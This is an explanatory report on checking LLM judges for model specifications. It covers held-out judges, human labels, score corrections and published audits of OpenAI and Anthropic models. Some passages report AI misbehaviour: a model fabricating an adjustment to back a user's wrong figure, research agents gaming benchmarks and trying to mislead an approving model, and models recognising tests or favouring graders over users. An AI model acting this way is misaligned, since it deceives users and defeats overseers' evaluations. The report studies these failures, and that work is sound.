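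Comparing the judges' verdicts on both drafts can help show whether the held-out judge is weak or the new draft is fitted to the design judge. If the held-out judge is weak, it will probably disagree with the design judge about as often on the original draft's replies as on the new ones. If the new draft is fitted to the design judge, the two judges should agree on most of the original replies and disagree mainly on the new ones, especially those containing the stock phrase. Replies that people have already labelled would give a more direct answer.

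A held-out judge may also have a bias that hides a real improvement. If it marks down expressions of doubt, as many judges do, the shop's score could fall because the assistant has started to admit when it doesn't know. The shop should look for such biases before the test. If it looks only after an unwelcome result, it may keep replacing judges until one gives the draft a good score, and that judge would no longer be held out.

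## What can check the judge itself?

A held-out judge is still a language model, so if it agrees with the design judge, both may be making the same mistake. To find out whether either is right, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from an LLM judge. That evidence can come from a program, from what happens after people act on the replies, or from human labels.

### Programs, outcomes and people

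A program can check anything the developer can state as an exact rule. At the kitchen-appliance shop, a short script could flag replies that give the wrong return period or contain a number missing from the fact sheet. It would catch the invented 70 degrees, but not "I may be mistaken, but the jug is dishwasher-safe". Programs can also be too strict. In Wahi's contract work, a quotation passed only if it shared at least half its words with the human reviewer's quotation. This rule rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording.

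Outcomes can reveal faults that a judge misses when it only reads. One of Wahi's judges gave a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1 because the code never released the memory it used. Running the service under heavy load would show that the expert was right, because it would eventually crash. The shop could count complaints and damaged jugs, but both arrive late, and many customers who get a wrong answer never complain. Outcomes are also a poor test of the shop's most important instruction, which is not to guess, because nobody complains when a guess happens to be right.

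Deciding whether a reply honestly admits doubt is therefore mostly a job for people. They can't read every reply, but they can label enough of them to measure how often the LLM judge is wrong.

### When people disagree

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, had 50 people rate replies against two lists of principles. For one list, people agreed with one another on whether a reply violated a principle 80% of the time, and a GPT-4.1 judge agreed with them 81% of the time. For the other list, the rates were 85% and 89%. Chance could account for much of this agreement. If only 10% of replies violate a principle, two people who each flag 10% at random will agree 82% of the time.

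Some disagreements arise because annotators don't follow the written rule, and better training might fix this. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave four annotators a long definition of non-violent crime that explicitly included piracy. Three of the four still didn't flag a request for help downloading a copyrighted film for free.

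Other disagreements are about what a good reply is. For *CoVal*, an OpenAI study, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people in 19 countries write and rate criteria for replies to contested questions. For a question about the economics of polygyny in Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wanted it, and another was that it should explain the Islamic context. More training won't settle such disagreements, so the developer has to decide whose standard the specification should follow.

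A single person's standard can also change while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners grading model outputs and found what it calls criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen.

This complicates the advice to describe the intended behaviour before testing. An employee at the shop might accept "I may be mistaken, but" in the first few replies, then start rejecting it after noticing how often an invented fact follows. If they label all of the old draft's replies before any of the new draft's, the new draft will look worse only because they have become stricter. It is better to let people practise on design questions until their criteria settle, then give them both drafts' test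 replies in random order without saying which is which. If a new criterion emerges during the test, they should apply it to both drafts.

### Correcting the judge's score

Labels can also correct the judge's score. The judge's sensitivity is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

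True pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula treats people's labels as the truth, so it assumes that they have already settled their disagreements.

For the shop's original draft, sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.80. The formula turns the reported 72.5% into 0.525/0.75, or 70%, which is correct. The same labels could still be used to correct the score of a new draft if the only change were a higher share of good replies. If 85% were good, the judge would report 83.75%, and the formula would correct this to 85%.

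The old error rates stop working when the new draft's replies fool the judge more often. In the stock-phrase example, using them to correct the reported 90.5% gives 94%, which is even further from the true 70%. Labels on the new draft's replies would show that specificity has fallen to 0.20, and the formula would then give 70% again. A developer therefore has to collect fresh labels on the final draft's replies.

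A judge's error rates can change just as much between two ordinary models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Mistral Large's score as a judge dropped similarly, from 0.38 to 0.09, so Gemma judging its own family can't be the only cause. On maths questions, Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same on both models' answers (0.67 and 0.64).

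Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, the corrected scores ranked the more accurate model below the other with high confidence. In simulations where the models truly differed by 5 points and the judge was poor, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one when the judge's quality differed enough between models. Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model and checking that the two values are close. The shop would then have to label replies from both drafts, which removes most of the benefit of reusing labels.

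Developers do reuse labels, sometimes without checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's results for 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. None of the labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, though some pairs in the full set did. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

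### How many labels does a correction need?

Even with fresh labels, the formula becomes imprecise once the judge is easily fooled, because it divides by Youden's index. In the shop's example the index falls from 0.75 to 0.15, so any uncertainty in the measured rates has five times as much effect. The table shows the 95% margins of error if people label 200 randomly chosen replies from the draft and the judge alone scores another 1,000.

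| Method | Original draft | Draft with the stock phrase |
|---|---|---|
| People's 200 labels alone | ±6.4 points | ±6.4 points |
| Standard correction | ±6.4 points | ±29 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points | ±6.2 points |

With the stock phrase, the shop would get a much better estimate by ignoring the judge and reporting the share of the 200 replies that people accepted. Even for the original draft, the standard correction is no more precise than the human labels alone. Its main advantage is that developers can reuse the judge's error rates, but revision can make those rates wrong.

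Prediction-powered inference starts from the people's labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

Estimate = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled replies − judge's pass rate on the labelled replies)

Suppose people accept 68% of the 200 labelled replies. The judge passes 89% of those replies and 90.5% of the other 1,000, which suggests the labelled replies were slightly worse than average. With λ at 0.3, the estimate rises from 68% to about 68.5%. The PPI++ version chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a judge whose verdicts are only weakly related to people's labels has little influence.

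*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found this method more precise than the standard correction for pass-or-fail verdicts. It needs labels from the draft under test, so developers are less tempted to rely on old ones. But *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions assume developers choose which items to label without regard to earlier results. The shop should therefore draw its 200 replies at random and keep any labels on suspicious-looking replies separate.

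A small number of labels still gives a rough answer. In one comparison from *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the standard correction reduced a difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, while a separate rater put it at 7.0. The paper concludes that 48 labels per condition are too few for a precise corrected figure.

The shop's fooled judge, which catches only a fifth of bad replies, is a realistic example. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring AI agents that carry out transactions caught about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could still be high, and only labels from people can put an upper limit on it.

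### Easy comparisons make a judge look reliable

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an LLM judge's verdicts with people's on replies from a newly trained model. Reflect-Reasoning trains a model to draft a reply, criticise it against whatever principles the prompt contains, and revise it. Models from the GPT family supplied the training verdicts, and Claude Opus 4.8 was the final judge. The researchers asked 162 people which of two replies followed the principles better, and compared the most common answer with Claude's.

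| Principles | Comparisons | People preferred the new model | Claude preferred the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, not used in training | 57 | 88.6% | 90.4% |
| Finance | 32 | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Medicine | 37 | 83.8% | 94.6% |
| All of the above | 126 | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Law | 32 | 84.4% | 64.1% |

People confirmed that the new model was better, with a figure of 85.3% compared with Claude's 91.3%. The 6-point difference is small enough to be chance, but Claude's figure was higher in all three areas, so Claude's figures may slightly overstate the gain.

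In law, Claude instead understated the gain by about 20 points. Bell and colleagues left law out of their main results because they could not validate the judge there. If they had included it, the averages would have been 85.1% for people and 85.8% for Claude. Errors in opposite directions would have cancelled out, so a developer who saw only those averages would think the judge was nearly perfect.

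The judge was also much less reliable on close comparisons. With the general principles, Claude matched people's most common answer 96.6% of the time when the alternative came from the untrained model. That fell to 60.7% when the alternative came from a stronger method, which prompted the untrained model to criticise and revise its reply. People found these close comparisons harder too. An annotator matched the others' most common answer 75.0% of the time in the easy comparisons and 65.6% in the close ones.

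Late drafts of a specification often differ only slightly, so comparisons between similar drafts better predict how a judge will perform on them. Labels on an obviously bad draft and an obviously good one could make the shop's judge look far more reliable than it is.

### Judges can be overfitted too

A developer who finds the judge's mistakes will want to rewrite its instructions. The labels that revealed those mistakes then become design data for the judge, and high agreement with them may just mean that the new instructions fit those examples.

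Wahi reports a case of this with a judge that rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. After tuning, it gave exactly the reference score for 80% of a small subset, but for only 51.9% of the full set. If the subset had 15 directories, as Wahi states in one place, the judge matched 12 of those 15 and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. (Elsewhere Wahi calls it a ten-case subset, in which case the rate on the rest was 45%.)

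Some of this drop may not be overfitting. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. A model labelled the other 39, after Wahi's team tuned it until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. The 51.9% agreement therefore mostly measures whether two models gave the same score, and the judge may have matched the labelling model less often than it would have matched people.

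Wahi also tried six versions of the judge on all 54 directories:

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches | Agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Limits on scores for code with memory leaks | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Limits on scores for interface code that leaves subscriptions open | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
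| 6 | Reasons before the score instead of after it | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewriting a rubric does little, while making the judge give its reasons first helps because the judge can no longer pick a score and then justify it. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the final version matched only three more directories than the original, and each version seems to have been run only once. The results do show that sensible-looking rubric changes can fail to improve a judge, which a developer would not have discovered without labels outside the tuning subset.

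The shop should therefore split its labelled replies in the same way as its questions, using some to improve the judge and keeping others to test it. Changing the judge's instructions also changes its error rates, so any earlier correction no longer applies.

The CoVal study tested its rubrics by asking people to rank replies. Hitzig and colleagues first turned people's criteria into a rubric for each of 986 questions, then ran a second study on 140 of those questions. Of the 982 people who ranked replies in the second study, 685 had helped write the criteria and 297 were new. Each person ranked three replies to a question: the favourite from the first study, a rewrite intended to meet more of the rubric's criteria, and a general rewrite that ignored the rubric.

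New and returning participants both preferred the reply with the higher rubric score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. When Hitzig and colleagues averaged everyone's rankings for each question, the rubric put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd, compared with 50% by chance. A version with at most four criteria did equally well. The rubrics therefore captured preferences that extended to new people and new replies. However, they predicted the crowd's average much better than any one person's choice, and small differences in rubric score predicted little about which reply people would prefer.

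This was a fairly gentle test, because only one of the three replies was written to score well on the rubric, and it was rewritten at most three times. Hitzig and colleagues warn that making the score a target could encourage long, checklist-style replies that meet the criteria only superficially.

### Using disagreement to find unclear rules

Judges can also help a developer find problems in a specification's wording. If two capable models read the same rule and reach opposite verdicts, the rule may be unclear. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, used this idea to write long definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. Models from different companies classified conversations using a draft definition. Another model traced each disagreement to a passage in the draft and proposed an edit, and a person decided whether to accept it.

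They then tested the finished definitions on conversations not used in the editing. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long definition, that rate fell to 0.4. Other reductions were smaller, such as the one from 4.1 to 2.2 for hateful content.

Three leading models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda read a sample of these cases and found that most were ambiguous. Each model had cited a real passage, but the passages supported different verdicts.

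Clearer wording may not explain the whole reduction. Under the harassment definition, judges were to flag a conversation only if it unambiguously met every requirement, and judges that flag very few conversations rarely disagree. If two judges each flag 2% of conversations at random, they disagree on about 39 in every 1,000. If each flags 0.2%, they disagree on only about 4, even though they are still flagging at random.

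A rule can also be clear but wrong. The first version of the harassment definition excluded political criticism of public figures. On a separate safety benchmark, it missed 65% of the requests that people labelled as harassment, and many of the misses were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. Disagreements between models exposed real faults in the definition, and the resulting edits lowered the miss rate, but only to 48%.

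Editing the text until the judges agree can also fit it to a reading they share. Suppose two judges disagree about whether the reply "I may be mistaken, but the jug is dishwasher-safe" tells the customer that the fact sheet leaves the question open. If the developer changes the criterion to "the reply expresses doubt", both judges will pass the reply. If the new criterion is "the reply states that the shop's information doesn't answer the question", both will fail it. Either edit ends the disagreement, but only the second matches what the shop wants.

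The developer should therefore decide what the rule means before looking for wording that makes the judges agree. Berlin and Swanda also warn that related models may share biases, which their disagreements won't reveal, so people should label some of the replies on which all the judges agree, as well as those on which they differ.

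## How are published model specifications tested today?

The shop's developer knows which judge shaped the system prompt, but outsiders usually don't know which judge shaped Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies publish test results and other researchers have run their own tests, usually scored by a language model. Whether that model is a held-out judge depends on how the company used its verdicts during development.

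### What the developers disclose

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Model Spec, the conversation, the tested model's reply and a short rubric, then scores the reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counts as compliant if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

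The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, also scored highest. Pombal and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's grading inflated its own score on a medical benchmark by about 4.6 points. That much inflation could have put GPT-5 Thinking ahead of GPT-5.4 Thinking in this evaluation, but it could explain only a small part of the 17-point lead over GPT-4o. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained GPT-4o may explain another part.

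The researchers also checked the rubrics against human judgment. For each conversation, they wrote example replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared those labels with the verdicts under the rubric. The labels provide evidence from outside the judge, but for replies written for the check, not for replies from the models being tested.

Guo and Wolfe don't say whether GPT-5 Thinking's verdicts also guided training, revisions of the Model Spec or the choice between versions of a model, and the omission isn't evidence either way. If the verdicts did, GPT-5 Thinking was a design judge, and its test scores could hide errors in its judgement that the models had learned to exploit. Otherwise, it was a held-out judge, though one from the same company as every model it graded.

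Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, has separate sections on adherence to the constitution and on self-preference. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the card, an investigator model creates situations in which following the constitution differs from generic good behaviour. The test covers 40 areas of the constitution and scores each conversation from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. Anthropic has said that Claude also ranks possible replies during training. It is unclear whether training and testing use the same models or grading instructions.

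The self-preference test measures whether Claude models rate a conversation higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, from the same outside summary, reports a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger bias for the older Haiku 4.5. The label therefore seems to have little effect on the newer models. But changing the label doesn't measure whether a model prefers a familiar style.

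Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that readers often can't tell from what companies disclose whether a behaviour in a specification has a matching test. For example, the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses actions that destroy data, but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Chan proposes that developers report results for every behaviour and describe how they train and check models against the specification. That description could name the judges used at each stage, although companies may consider some of these details commercially sensitive.

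Chan also warns that pressure to publish good results could lead companies to write vaguer rules or leave out difficult ones. The specification would then fit its test better without any change in the model's behaviour.

### Do the specification, the model and the judge agree?

Outsiders can test whether a company's specification and models are consistent with each other, even if they can't see how the company developed them. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, propose a minimum standard: a company's model should satisfy the company's own specification when that company's model is the judge. They call this three-way consistency, and test it as follows:

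1. Take one statement from a specification, such as OpenAI's instruction to be rationally optimistic.
2. Have a language model invent situations that test it, such as a student who has just failed an exam, and write prompts for them.
3. Run the prompts on a model, have a judge rate the results from 1 to 5, and use the ratings to guide the next round of prompts.
4. Choose 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the ratings, so that the set draws out both good and bad replies.
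5. Give these prompts to the models under test, and have a judge decide whether each reply follows the statement.

While researchers were building the prompt set, GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts, answered them and judged the answers. The finished set had 2,360 prompts for 118 statements taken from OpenAI's Model Spec, an early version of Anthropic's constitution, and the rules Google DeepMind wrote for its 2022 research model Sparrow. With each company's own model as the judge, consistency was 81.6% for Anthropic, 75.9% for OpenAI and 64% for Google.

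These numbers don't reliably rank the companies, because the specification and the judge change along with the model. Anthropic's statements may be easier to follow, or Claude may be a more lenient judge. GPT-4.1's ratings also determined which prompts were included, so the set may favour or disadvantage GPT-4.1. Google's score is the hardest to interpret because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models. The percentages also don't estimate how often models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts to produce some failures.

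Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the scores changed little. This makes it less likely that the original scores came mainly from judges favouring their own company's model, but it is weaker evidence against errors that all three judges share.

Low consistency shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie with the model, the judge or the specification. For example, OpenAI's rule on imminent harm told models to try to prevent the harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the replies as violations. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording rather than its purpose. Training a model on those verdicts could make it less helpful in an emergency.

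High consistency is less informative, because the same misunderstanding can affect both the reply and the verdict. A model that mistakes the shop's stock phrase for honest doubt would both write the phrase and accept it, so its three-way consistency could be perfect.

### An audit run by Claude models

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) tests models under more pressure. The researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable clauses and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each clause, they used the auditing tool Petri to have a Claude model invent a situation and hold a conversation of up to 30 turns with the model under test, sometimes with simulated tools. The auditor was Claude Opus 4.5 for the constitution and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the Model Spec.

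Automatic scoring first flagged possible violations. Several copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 then read each flagged conversation alongside the specification and either confirmed the violation, rejected it or sent it to a second round for a final decision. A researcher also spot-checked some conversations, including ones the scoring had not flagged.

| Model | Specification | Conversations | Flagged | Confirmed | Violation rate |
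|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic's | 200 | 74 | 30 | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic's | 205 | 20 | 4 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Anthropic's | 207 | 53 | 31 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's | 197 | 65 | 23 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | OpenAI's | 197 | 20 | 7 | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenAI's | 197 | 30 | 11 | 5.6% |

Both families improved on their own company's specification. The falls are too large to be sampling noise alone, and they appear in both the flagged and the confirmed cases. The exact rates are less certain. The researchers ran each clause only once to limit costs, and a second set of their counts has 27 of 37 flagged cases confirmed for Sonnet 4, and two of five for Sonnet 4.6.

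Claude models created, scored and reviewed the conversations, so favouritism could have lowered Claude's violation rates. But simple favouritism doesn't explain why the same process found a high violation rate for Sonnet 4, or why it gave GPT-5.2 a slightly lower rate than Sonnet 4.6 on OpenAI's specification. In the test of Anthropic's constitution, however, the auditor, the reviewers and the most improved models all came from Anthropic. If these models have learned the same mistaken reading of a clause, the audit would probably miss it. Reviewers from another company, or people labelling a random sample of unflagged conversations, could test for that.

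The researchers also used SURF, which searches for single prompts that reliably make a model break a rule. On 55 high-priority clauses of the constitution, it found 101 confirmed violations by Sonnet 4.5 and 106 by Sonnet 4.6, although Petri had found a much lower violation rate for the newer model. Sonnet 4.6 therefore still had many failures that Petri's conversations had not revealed. The counts aren't failure rates, because SURF concentrates on the weaknesses that are easiest to trigger.

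For Sonnet 4.6, 72% of these violations were invented claims or data. In one case, a user asked how much to save each month and insisted the answer be $154.47. The model correctly calculated $132.42, then gave the user's figure and made up an adjustment to justify it. This is close to the failure the shop wants to prevent, and a skilled auditor using long conversations had not identified it as a major weakness.

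The researchers say they can't determine from outside what caused the improvement. Training on the specifications, better training in general, and a growing ability to recognise tests may each have contributed. Claude's violation rate had already fallen from 15.0% to 7.3% between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers understand that Anthropic introduced its special training on the constitution later.

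### Optimising on some tests and checking with others

An Anthropic research project is a clearer example of keeping design and test data apart. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and hiding uncertainty. The training targeted these behaviours directly, without using a constitution.

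The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on small open-weight models. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five fixed benchmarks, whose test questions it never saw. The researchers then chose the leading method that did best on another benchmark, which they had hidden from the agents. They tested the chosen method in open-ended Petri conversations, which they had not used to choose it. In the terms used for the shop, the fixed benchmarks were the design set, the hidden benchmark was the selection set, and the Petri conversations were the test set.

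For all ten behaviours, the method that scored best on the fixed benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the Petri comparisons and helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Using several different tests during design therefore seems to have made overfitting harder.

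Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri conversations, so the agents and the final judge came from the same model family. The rules banned methods that trained on text from the agents or from any stronger model, which makes it less likely that the trained models scored well just by copying Claude's style. Rescoring the conversations with a judge from another family could still show whether some of the gain came from shared preferences.

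Scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, also fell with these methods in all ten main runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With 200 prompts, the pass-or-fail check could reliably reject only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points, so every chosen method passed despite the lower scores. Any one of these falls could be noise, but noise probably doesn't explain a fall in all ten runs.

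A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved copying a benchmark's format into the training data, and eight involved trying to mislead the model that approved proposals (some cases involved more than one of these). Only one of the 39, a rerun that scored higher by chance, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a final method. These counts include only the cases the monitor caught, and the monitor was the same model as the agents.

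A further experiment, on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, did not keep this separation. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and optimised the Petri score directly. The best set reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any training data that made the model noticeably more aware of being tested or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Even with these checks, the 65% is not an independent test result, because the agent used the same score to select the training data.

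### What outside assessors can see

An outside assessor with enough access could find out which judges a company used for training and which for testing. So far, assessors have mostly studied broader risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that covers whether its models might cause serious harm by acting against human intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as fairly lightweight and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

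Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but didn't change any of its conclusions. The review is therefore an independent assessment of the company's evidence, though METR did not independently repeat the company's tests.

More access doesn't guarantee that the public will see more evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much greater access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know how much of the evidence they can't check.

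OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations. The most relevant is with Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will spend six weeks at the company examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will assess the tests as well as the models. It is unclear whether they will also trace which judges supplied training rewards.

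Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff will study models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their work. Access to the earlier stages also matters for assessing LLM judges, because an assessor who receives only the finished model can't tell which of a judge's verdicts shaped it.

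*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports that this access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of that promise.

### When the model recognises the test

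If a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual, even an independent and accurate judge will overestimate how well the model behaves elsewhere, because the judge can score only the replies from the test.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model adhered to the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also that it mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. This doesn't show that recognising tests caused the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

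Training against a judge may make this problem worse. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues. Such a model might follow its specification most carefully when it expects a grader to read the reply.
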